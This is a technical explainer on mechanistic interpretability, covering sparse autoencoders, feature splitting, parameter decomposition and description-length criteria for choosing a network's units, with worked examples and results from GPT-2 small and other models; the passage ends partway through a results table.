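# Parameter decomposition and description length as ways to identify a neural network's mechanisms

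## What a single correct decomposition of a network would require

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. Most work in the field starts by splitting the network into parts, in the hope that each part is a mechanism, a piece of the computation that does a distinct job. There are endlessly many ways to split a network, so researchers have built methods meant to choose a split without relying on the analyst's judgment. These methods search for the parts that the computation needs and prefer the shortest description of them. Some split the numbers that pass through a network, while others, called parameter decomposition, split its weights. Researchers dispute whether such a search finds one correct answer or an answer its designer built in, and part of the dispute is over what "one correct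 answer" would mean.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, the activation vector, by a table of numbers, the weight matrix. Between multiplications, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Inside the model, a running vector called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer.

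Neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, are the obvious candidates for parts but make poor units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small ReLU networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which works as long as only a few features are present at once. It is harder to determine how much superposition a real layer contains. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), whether a layer is judged to hold more features than dimensions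 depends on the list of features, the error tolerance and the class of decoder that the tester picks, all of which are choices made before any decomposition starts.

The standard tool for pulling overlapping directions apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f's are non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. One dictionary entry together with its activation value is a latent. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), the squared error of the reconstruction x̂ plus a penalty S on non-sparse activity, at a price λ. The analyst sets that price, or in some versions fixes the number of active latents directly, and also sets the size of the dictionary. (MDL-SAEs, which score a dictionary by its description length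 in bits, are an attempt to choose such settings by a rule.)

### The freedom in a weight matrix

Anyone who splits weights instead of activations meets the problem of choice in its barest form. The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ. It reads one direction, by taking the dot product of the input with v, and writes the result along one other direction, u. Every weight matrix W is a sum of such pieces:

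W = u₁vᵀ₁ + u₂vᵀ₂ + … = UVᵀ

with the u's as the columns of U and the v's as the columns of V. Now take any invertible square matrix M of matching size. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity,

(UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ) = UVᵀ = W.

Pairing each column of UM with the corresponding row of M⁻¹Vᵀ gives a new set of rank-one pieces with the same sum as the original set. The network's behaviour depends only on this sum, so it is the same for both sets.

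The two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, splits naturally into one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. It also splits into a less natural pair, in which the first piece maps (a, b) to (a − b, 0) and the second maps it to (b, b). These outputs again sum to (a, b). If UVᵀ is one way to split a matrix, any invertible matrix M gives another, (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ). For a full-rank matrix with 768 rows and columns, split into 768 pieces, M has 589,824 entries. Only 768 of those degrees of freedom leave the pieces unchanged, because they just rescale the vectors within each piece (such as doubling u and halving v). The other 589,056 change the pieces. With more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which superposition requires, the freedom grows further, because one can add to Vᵀ anything that U maps to zero without changing the product.

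A decomposition is called parameter-faithful if its parts add up to the original weights. This property is useful because it ties the parts to the actual network, but it isn't enough to determine which decomposition is correct. Similarly, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but still a bad decomposition, because it is needlessly long and each of its parts does several jobs.

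One can always make the decomposition of a matrix unique by imposing an arbitrary constraint. For example, the singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, requires the read directions to be mutually perpendicular, and the write directions too. If the pieces differ in strength, exactly one split of the matrix meets this requirement, up to sign. But there is little reason to think those pieces are the network's mechanisms, because the calculation ignores the data and the nonlinear functions, and it cannot return more pieces than the rank of the matrix.

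### Four senses of "canonical"

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical when it is unique, complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). For a method that finds its units by minimising a loss, the word "unique" can carry at least four different claims:

1. A fixed loss has one optimum, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the parts.
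2. Training runs that differ only in their random seed arrive at the same parts.
3. The parts stay the same when the analyst changes the settings of the loss within reason, for instance the dictionary size or the price of sparsity.
4. The parts depend on no analyst's choice at all, including the choice of the loss, of the data and of what counts as simple.

Even if a loss has a single optimum, gradient descent can miss it and end somewhere different on each run. Runs can also agree because they share an initialisation method, even when the loss has many equally good solutions. And an exact, repeatable answer can still be an artefact of the data. Principal component analysis, the counterpart of the singular value decomposition for a cloud of data points, is an example. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, computed principal components on different text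 collections and compared them, using a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a match (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Most pairs of collections shared no components, and no pair shared more than 15%. SAE dictionaries trained on these collections shared 26 to 59% of their directions, although they had no guarantee of a unique optimum.

It may be unrealistic to expect any method's results to be independent of every choice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) criticizes researchers for invoking atomicity, uniqueness and completeness without first stating what the units are for. In its framework, each layer has an ideal number of concepts. An SAE with fewer latents than that misses or merges concepts, and one with more contains dead or duplicate latents. But the set of concepts is defined at a particular level of detail, which someone has to choose. Stability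 across reasonable settings is therefore the more practical test, and it was the first one that SAEs had trouble passing.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same 512-neuron layer. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one active mostly on the letters in such strings, one mostly on the digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. When several narrower latents replace a broad one like this, it is called feature splitting.

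They did not see the finding as a problem. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller one represents the same features more coarsely. If so, the choice of size matters little, because a small dictionary summarises a large one. This fits less well with their observation that latents could merge as well as split from one size to the next, which means the refinement was not a tree.

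Another reading of splitting is that the narrow latents are composites, which the sparsity penalty favours. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for every combination. A blue square then activates only one latent, so the penalty is lower, and the reconstruction is just as good. The network is the same in both cases, so in this example the larger dictionary gives the analyst a worse account of the network's units.

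### Stitching and meta-SAEs

To find out which interpretation is right, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, they could insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent. It can replace related latents in the smaller SAE but can't simply be added to them.

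Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds through exploratory analysis. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 fell below the threshold when compared with the smallest, which has 768. Adding these to the 768-latent SAE lowered its mean squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where that latent is active, the small SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

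So small dictionaries are incomplete, and their errors come partly from missing features. The error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at the smallest to 1.14 at the largest, so the series showed no obvious place to stop. Incompleteness alone does little to undermine the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, which concerned dictionaries of unlimited size. The stronger evidence against it is that some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

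The second experiment tried to break down these composites with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, allowing an average of four active meta-latents per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. In these cases, the large dictionary's latents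 were combinations of latents already in the small one.

The experiment establishes that many latents in a large dictionary have interpretable parts, so a larger dictionary does not guarantee smaller units. But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. To check that the parts made sense, the team gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough resemblance was often enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size, which the team had to choose.

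Both experiments bear on the third sense of canonical because they vary the dictionary size and show that the units change. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, though other studies find that the random seed alone can change the features. Leask and colleagues concluded that practitioners should choose a size to suit the task, and they left open whether canonical units exist. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs.

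Newer evidence supports the opposite view. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. The researchers also found that features lost at mid-sized dictionaries could return in larger ones. At 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048, it had split, and the remaining general latent responded to only 24% of words beginning with "ab". At 131,072, a general latent responded to 95% of them, alongside separate latents for "ab", "ap" and others. The researchers propose that activations are sums of fixed atoms, that larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common, and that mid-sized dictionaries merge a parent with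 its children to save space.

This fits the stitching result, since rarer atoms would show up as novel latents. It conflicts with the more pessimistic reading of the meta-SAEs, and the conflict seems to be due to sparsity. When Peng and colleagues allowed their smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the "a" latent stopped splitting. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every size, which may have been too few for the larger ones. A stable dictionary may therefore exist at the right number of active latents, but the theory assumes that number is already known. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested residual streams, where Leask and colleagues ran their experiments.

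### Counting only what the computation uses

An SAE's loss depends on the activations at one place in a network, but not on what the network does with them afterwards. The later methods try to fix this by counting something as a mechanism only if the network's computation uses it. Braun and colleagues, who cite the failure of SAEs to find canonical units as one of their motives, explain the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector, with one entry for each of the network's weights, implements it. Such vectors are called parameter components. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, but ablating the vector, which means removing it from the weights, leaves the output on all other inputs unchanged.

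In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) mention two mechanical reasons why weights can go unused: the current activations may be perpendicular to the direction the weights read, or a later ReLU may be at zero. They require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because two parts might cancel each other. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, but both count as used because removing either one alone would change it.

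Preferring decompositions that need as few pieces as possible per input narrows the choice, as a toy network shows. The network compresses five input features into two dimensions through a matrix with two rows and five columns. Two rank-one pieces can add up to that matrix, but a typical input then needs both. If the matrix is split into its five columns instead, an input with one feature present needs only one piece. The column split is better by this criterion, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) recovered those columns by training.

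They then put a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle of the same network. Almost every input uses the whole matrix, so no change of basis gives a shorter description, and the method returned two pieces that sum to the identity. They write that the fifty pieces in a similar case "need not align with any particular basis". They regard this as harmless because the pieces always act together and belong to one larger mechanism. But the test of use determines only the group of pieces here, and the way the group is divided remains as arbitrary as before.

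Computing whether a part is "used" also requires specifying which inputs to consider and how much the output must change to count. There must be a simplicity requirement too, because otherwise the whole network qualifies as a single part that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the properties they want can trade off against one another, and that in practice they give each a numerical weight. A footnote in the 2026 paper raises a more basic doubt, which is that calling the resulting parts a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that networks beyond the toy scale have true mechanisms.

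## Measuring a sparse autoencoder's explanation in bits

Ordinary SAE training measures simplicity by counting active latents or penalising something close to that count. This favours composite latents such as "blue square" and ignores the larger dictionary they require. One remedy is to measure the whole explanation in bits, which puts the number of active latents, the precision of their values and the size of the dictionary on a single scale.

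### Two-part codes

A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message, and a good code gives shorter strings to more common messages. The ideal length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits, so a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Any probability model of some data can therefore be used to compress the data, and the better the model predicts the data, the shorter the compressed version is.

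The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen pioneered, turns this into a way of choosing models. The receiver doesn't know the model in advance, so the sender has to transmit it as well:

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

This is a two-part code, and MDL selects the model with the shortest total length. Suppose the data are a thousand points scattered around a straight line. The sender can transmit the line's slope and intercept and each point's small distance from the line, which takes far fewer bits than the raw heights. A curve through every point would leave no distances to send, but describing the curve would take about as many bits as sending the raw heights.

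Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied MDL to image dictionaries long before SAEs became popular in interpretability. A standard denoising method of the time had six parameters that users tuned by performance alone. Ramírez and Sapiro counted the bits for the dictionary, the coefficients and the remaining error, and chose the dictionary's size and the number of active entries to minimize the total. They describe the result as parameter-free, but explain that choosing a code amounts to choosing a probability model. In MDL such a model is only a tool for compression, so a short description is evidence that a dictionary has captured regularities in the data, not that its entries produced the data.

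Real numbers can have endless decimals, so the sender must round them, and halving the rounding step adds one bit to every number sent. The total added is larger for an SAE with more active latents, because the sender must send more numbers. Comparisons between SAEs with different numbers of active latents therefore can't drop these bits as a constant, even though comparisons between models often do.

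### Sending activations through an SAE

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way to send a network's activations from a sender to a receiver. The two first agree on ε, the largest error they will accept. For each input, the sender runs the SAE's encoder and transmits which latents are active and their values. The receiver uses the decoder, which contains the dictionary, to rebuild an approximate activation vector. The description length is the total number of bits needed for the latents and the decoder. Among all SAEs that stay within ε, the one with the shortest description is "ε-MDL-optimal".

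The decoder goes out once, while the latents go out again for every input. With enough data the decoder's share per input becomes negligible, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out. The remaining cost per input is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits per value. Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, and its value takes B more. A wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same error but makes each name longer, so neither extreme should win.

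*Interpretability as Compression* illustrates the formula with an open-source SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. At 7 bits per value, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. At the opposite extreme is a hypothetical dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, so that a single latent is always enough. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, but the formula gives about 2,006, with 1,999 bits to name the entry and 7 for its value. According to a reply to a reader's question under the paper's forum version, the 13,993 came from multiplying 1,999 by 7. The corrected figure is still higher than the SAE's, but by a much smaller margin.

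The comparison is also uneven, as they acknowledge, because the SAE captures 93% of the variance while they treat the two extremes as lossless. It does little to settle how large a realistic dictionary should be. Doubling Bloom's dictionary would add one bit per active latent, which a drop in L0 from 65 to 62 would offset, so the formula penalizes wide dictionaries only weakly.

The formula gives an upper bound because it treats all latents as equally likely to be active. For actual measurements, Ayonrinde and colleagues round each latent's values, record the frequency p of each rounded value, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, the average number of bits an ideal code needs. Reporting whether a latent is on takes only 0.08 bits per token if it is active 1% of the time.

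### Latents that can be understood separately

The shortest code isn't necessarily readable. A powerful nonlinear decoder could compress activations further than a sum of directions can, but the meaning of one latent might then depend on the values of all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn what each one does.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, called independent additivity, that the explanation of several active latents be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. For verbal explanations, "sum" can mean stringing words together, as in "big blue bouncy ball". For activations it means adding vectors, so the ordinary SAE decoder meets this requirement.

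The requirement also restricts the code. The bits for a set of latents must be the sum of the bits for each one, so the sender can't save bits by using the fact that two latents tend to occur together. The code can still include one kind of dependence, a tree in which a latent can be active only when its parent is. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE might learn one latent for birds and one for other animals, which takes 0.573 bits per input. With a tree, the sender first sends whether the input mentions an animal, then sends whether it is a bird only if the answer is yes, which takes 0.569 bits. The tree's code is never longer, but here it saves less than 1%. The tree also has a higher L0, since a bird now activates two latents, so minimising L0 would favour the ordinary SAE.

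In this framework, the analyst first decides which kinds of decoder a person could follow, then looks for the shortest description that uses one of them. A good explanation therefore depends on that choice as well as on the number of bits.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

The analyst first fixes the error tolerance ε and trains SAEs of many sizes and sparsities that meet it. The analyst then rounds each SAE's latent values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds ε, which determines the precision. Finally, they add up the entropies for each SAE and select the one with the smallest total.

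Ayonrinde and colleagues carried this out on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They aimed for a mean squared error of 0.0150 and found that using about 5 bits per value changed the error by only 0.0001, roughly as much as it varied between their SAEs anyway. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and their description length grew in proportion to L0. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and their descriptions were long because identifying latents took many bits. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, with latents that look like pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

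This result is encouraging because most people would pick strokes as the parts of a digit, and the procedure doesn't specify them. But the SAEs were trained directly on images, so the strokes aren't parts of any network's computation. The GPT-2 figures do involve a network, but they come from applying a formula to someone else's SAE. *Interpretability as Compression*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, doesn't include a search for the SAE with the shortest description on a language model.

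Ayonrinde and colleagues trained each SAE with its usual loss and used description length only to choose among the finished SAEs. They list having to train so many SAEs as a limitation, and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss in future work.

### Feature splitting in bits

Some feature splitting is desirable. A latent for mathematical terms may split into separate latents for quantifiers and category theory, which are distinct concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues want to prevent latents that merely combine directions the dictionary already has. Their toy model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE can learn one latent for each feature, or three latents that never occur together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Both versions give the same reconstruction, but the three-latent version always has the lower L0.

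The three-latent version has a shorter description only if A and B appear together often enough. Suppose each appears on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they appear together on 1% of inputs, and the description takes 0.954 bits per input with three latents and 0.938 with two. If they appear together on 5% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.859 bits. Three latents give the shorter description once A and B appear together on more than about 2.5% of inputs. Counting bits therefore gives a rule for when to give a combination its own latent, which the L0 penalty can't do.

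*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), on which Ayonrinde also worked, goes further by listing undesired splitting, the choice of dictionary size and the uniqueness of the explanation as problems that description length has solved. That claim is too strong, as the network of Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes shows when each input contains one coloured shape and all nine combinations are equally common. Six latents for the individual colours and shapes, each active on a third of inputs, need 5.51 bits. Nine latents for the combinations, each active on a ninth of inputs, need only 4.53 bits and also have a lower L0. Splitting off "blue square" alone would raise the description length to 5.70 bits, so checking one pair at a time would miss the dictionary with the shorter description.

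This happens because of independent additivity, under which the code sends each latent separately. The code therefore can't use the fact that an object with one colour has no other, and this wastes more bits with the six-latent dictionary than with the nine-latent one. A code that used these exclusions would need 3.17 bits for either dictionary. The six-latent dictionary of simple parts would then have the shorter total description, because it stores six directions instead of nine. So the bit count can favour the simple parts in this example, but only with a different code and only if it includes the bits needed to store the dictionary.

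The 2024 experiments did not compare repeated runs to check whether the explanation is unique. *Evaluating Explanations* leaves open whether SAE explanations are "hard to vary", meaning that changing their details would stop them from accounting for the same activations.

Short codes can also mix concepts that people would keep apart. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) adopt the picture of sender and receiver, but they measure code length by L0 alone and don't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. In one of their cases, a dictionary has two latents for three concepts, say fire, smoke and rain. The SAE could represent smoke and rain and ignore fire, or use one latent for fire and smoke together and one for rain. When both latents may be active at once, the joint latent gives the lower error exactly when smoke occurs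 with fire more often than without it. They prove more generally that requiring each latent to represent only one concept can never lower the best achievable L0 or error, and often raises one of them. Their detailed results assume perpendicular concepts and a dictionary too small to hold them all, so they may not carry over to very wide SAEs. Still, the paper makes it hard to argue that an SAE must have found the right concepts because its code is short and accurate.

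### The settings that decide the winner

Even when the bit count gives a clear answer, that answer depends on how one counts. Suppose two SAEs have equal reconstruction error, but one has 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40, while the other has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32. Identifying a latent takes 12 bits in the smaller dictionary and 16 in the larger one. With b bits for each active latent's value, the first SAE takes 40 × (12 + b) bits per token and the second takes 32 × (16 + b).

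| How the bits are counted | 4,096 latents | 65,536 latents | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits per value | 600 | 608 | small dictionary |
| 4 bits per value | 640 | 640 | tie |
| 8 bits per value | 800 | 768 | large dictionary |
| 8 bits per value, active latents sent as an unordered set | 641 | 650 | small dictionary |
| 8 bits per value, dictionary charged over 1 million tokens | 825 | 1,171 | small dictionary |

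The first three rows differ only in numerical precision. The small dictionary uses eight more values per token, so each extra bit of precision adds eight more bits per token to its description than to the other dictionary's, which eliminates its advantage at b = 4. In the 2024 procedure, the analyst decides how much extra error rounding may cause, and this tolerance sets a lower limit on b. Ayonrinde and colleagues used one precision for all latents, although some may need only an on/off signal. When a reader asked in the forum discussion whether one SAE could be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one, the researchers replied that they expected this at a constant bit rate but hadn't tested it rigorously.

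The fourth row changes the code for the indices. The formula counts the bits needed to send an ordered list of active latents, but the receiver only needs the set. Sending the set takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096, which is 321 bits instead of 480. The large dictionary saves less because it has fewer active latents to put in order. With this code, the tie moves from 4 bits per value to about 9. For Bloom's GPT-2 SAE, the same change would shorten the description from 1,405 bits to about 1,100.

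Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary matters most when data are limited. If each dictionary direction has 768 entries at 8 bits each, the large dictionary takes 377 million bits more than the small one. It saves 32 bits per token, so it needs about 12 million tokens to make up the difference. If the dictionary's bits were not counted, a lookup table with one row for each of a billion training tokens could identify any of those tokens' activations with about 30 bits, far fewer than any SAE needs. Counting the several thousand bits in each row rules this table out, as does requiring the error to stay within ε on new data. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the error on test data when the dataset is small.

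All five rows assume equal error, but the analyst also chooses how much error to tolerate and how to measure it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while preserving different information. Deshpande also trained pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, penalizing one SAE in each pair for changing the predictions that simple linear predictors make from the activations. In three pairs with nearly the same squared error, the penalty reduced the distortion of these predictions by 10.6 to 11.4%. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow ε to limit the damage to the network's own predictions instead of reconstruction error, which brings the test closer to methods that train dictionaries on the model's output.

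### Codes built since 2024

The most complete bit count so far comes from a team that includes Pearce and Sharkey. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are blocks, small groups of directions that switch on together. A block can represent a feature that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve, for which an SAE needs a separate latent for each range of angles. Their total has four parts:

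bits per input = active blocks + values inside them + remaining error + dictionary ÷ number of inputs

The active blocks are counted as an unordered set. If 8 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks are active, identifying them takes 81 bits, while identifying their 24 directions individually among 12,288 would take 247 bits.

Unlike the 2024 version, this code counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary, and it derives the precision of each value from the tolerated error δ. A coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or none if its variance is below δ. Above δ, it takes one more bit each time its variance quadruples. This formula assumes that the values are normally distributed. The code also counts the bits needed to describe the remaining error, so SAEs with different reconstruction errors can be compared.

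To set the tolerance, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until its performance on practical tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation held up until the activations kept only about 80% of their variance, but depth estimation required about 90%, so the tolerance still depends on which task the analyst cares about. They then trained 288 dictionaries in three designs. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every tolerance they tried. The best block size was two to four dimensions in the design with the clearest optimum and one to three in another. A block size of one gives an ordinary SAE. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks shorten descriptions than in any particular block size.

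For the search for canonical units, it matters more that a different kind of part describes the same activations in fewer bits than exactly how many bits it saves. A search limited to SAEs would have found the shortest SAE without revealing this alternative, because minimizing description length only finds the shortest description among the candidates included. Any rotation of the directions within a block also gives the same reconstruction, so the code identifies a subspace but not its axes, much as parameter decomposition did not identify a preferred basis for the identity matrix.

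Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend the two-part code from activations to explanations of whole models. One part is the length of the explanation, and the other is the information needed to correct it until it matches the model. Since researchers have full access to the model, the team prefers to find the least complex explanation whose mismatch stays under a user-specified threshold, rather than minimize the sum of the two parts. They accept that an explanation's complexity in human terms depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. This raises the question of whether any measure of description length can avoid that dependence, including one applied to pieces of weight matrices.

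Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SAEs shorten the description of a network's activations, while their own method shortens the description of the weights used on each input. They consider both to be proxies for their actual goal, a short description of the computation that turns inputs into outputs.

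## Training dictionaries on the model's output

A short description of an activation vector can include much that the rest of the network doesn't use. Squared error prioritises directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not any later layer uses them. End-to-end training instead replaces the original activations with the SAE's output and penalises the resulting change in the network's predictions.

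### Variation the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. In their simplest example, a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. If all the data points lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace that curve too, and a good compression of the activations will describe it even though no step of the network's computation uses it.

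In another of their examples, a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates x². The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum that comes close to x². Activity along the nine perpendicular directions is a by-product of the calculation. An SAE trained on the ten activations will probably miss the important direction, because only the next weight matrix shows which one it is.

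Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the direction along which the activations entering layer 10 of GPT-2 small vary most. Its largest values occur at the first position of a text. At all other positions, the team replaced the component along this direction with the component from a different text, and the model's predictions barely changed. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. An ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction accurately at every position, and its dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. An SAE trained partly on the model's output had only two latents in the same region, and it reproduced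 the direction well at the first position (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Some of the 593 latents were individually interpretable, but the variation they shared had little effect on the model's predictions.

Dominant directions also distort the standard score for SAEs, the share of variance they explain. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

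unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, multiplying by 1 − w shrinks the second error almost 900-fold. The model's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan then removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards. This lowered the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of the remaining error has some other cause. Their correction also doesn't account for what the network does with its activations.

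### Three losses

Braun and Sharkey, who wrote the 2024 paper with two others, later helped develop parameter decomposition. The paper compares SAEs trained with three losses. Let a be the activation vector at layer l, â the SAE's reconstruction of it, and f the list of latent values. Let y and ŷ be the network's next-token probabilities without and with the SAE inserted.

- Local: ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁
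- End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁
- End-to-end with later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

The local loss is the ordinary SAE loss. All three losses penalize the sum of the latent values, ‖f‖₁, with coefficient φ. The end-to-end loss replaces the reconstruction error with a comparison of the model's output probability distributions with and without the SAE inserted. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training changes only the SAE.

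The last loss adds the squared differences between the activations with and without the SAE at each layer k after l, where L is the number of layers and β is the weight on these differences. It leaves out layer l itself, so the SAE can drop variation there that later layers don't use. But Braun and colleagues point out that the added term may also reward latents that matter less for the output, since later activations contain unused variation of their own.

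### Fewer latents for the same predictions

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10. Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 1,024-token stretches of web text. The team compared SAEs by how much inserting each one raised the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) for the actual next token. Without an SAE, this loss was 3.139. The table shows SAEs with roughly similar loss increases. "Latents in use" are those that activated at least once across 500,000 tokens.

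| Layer | Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
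| 10 | end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | with later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

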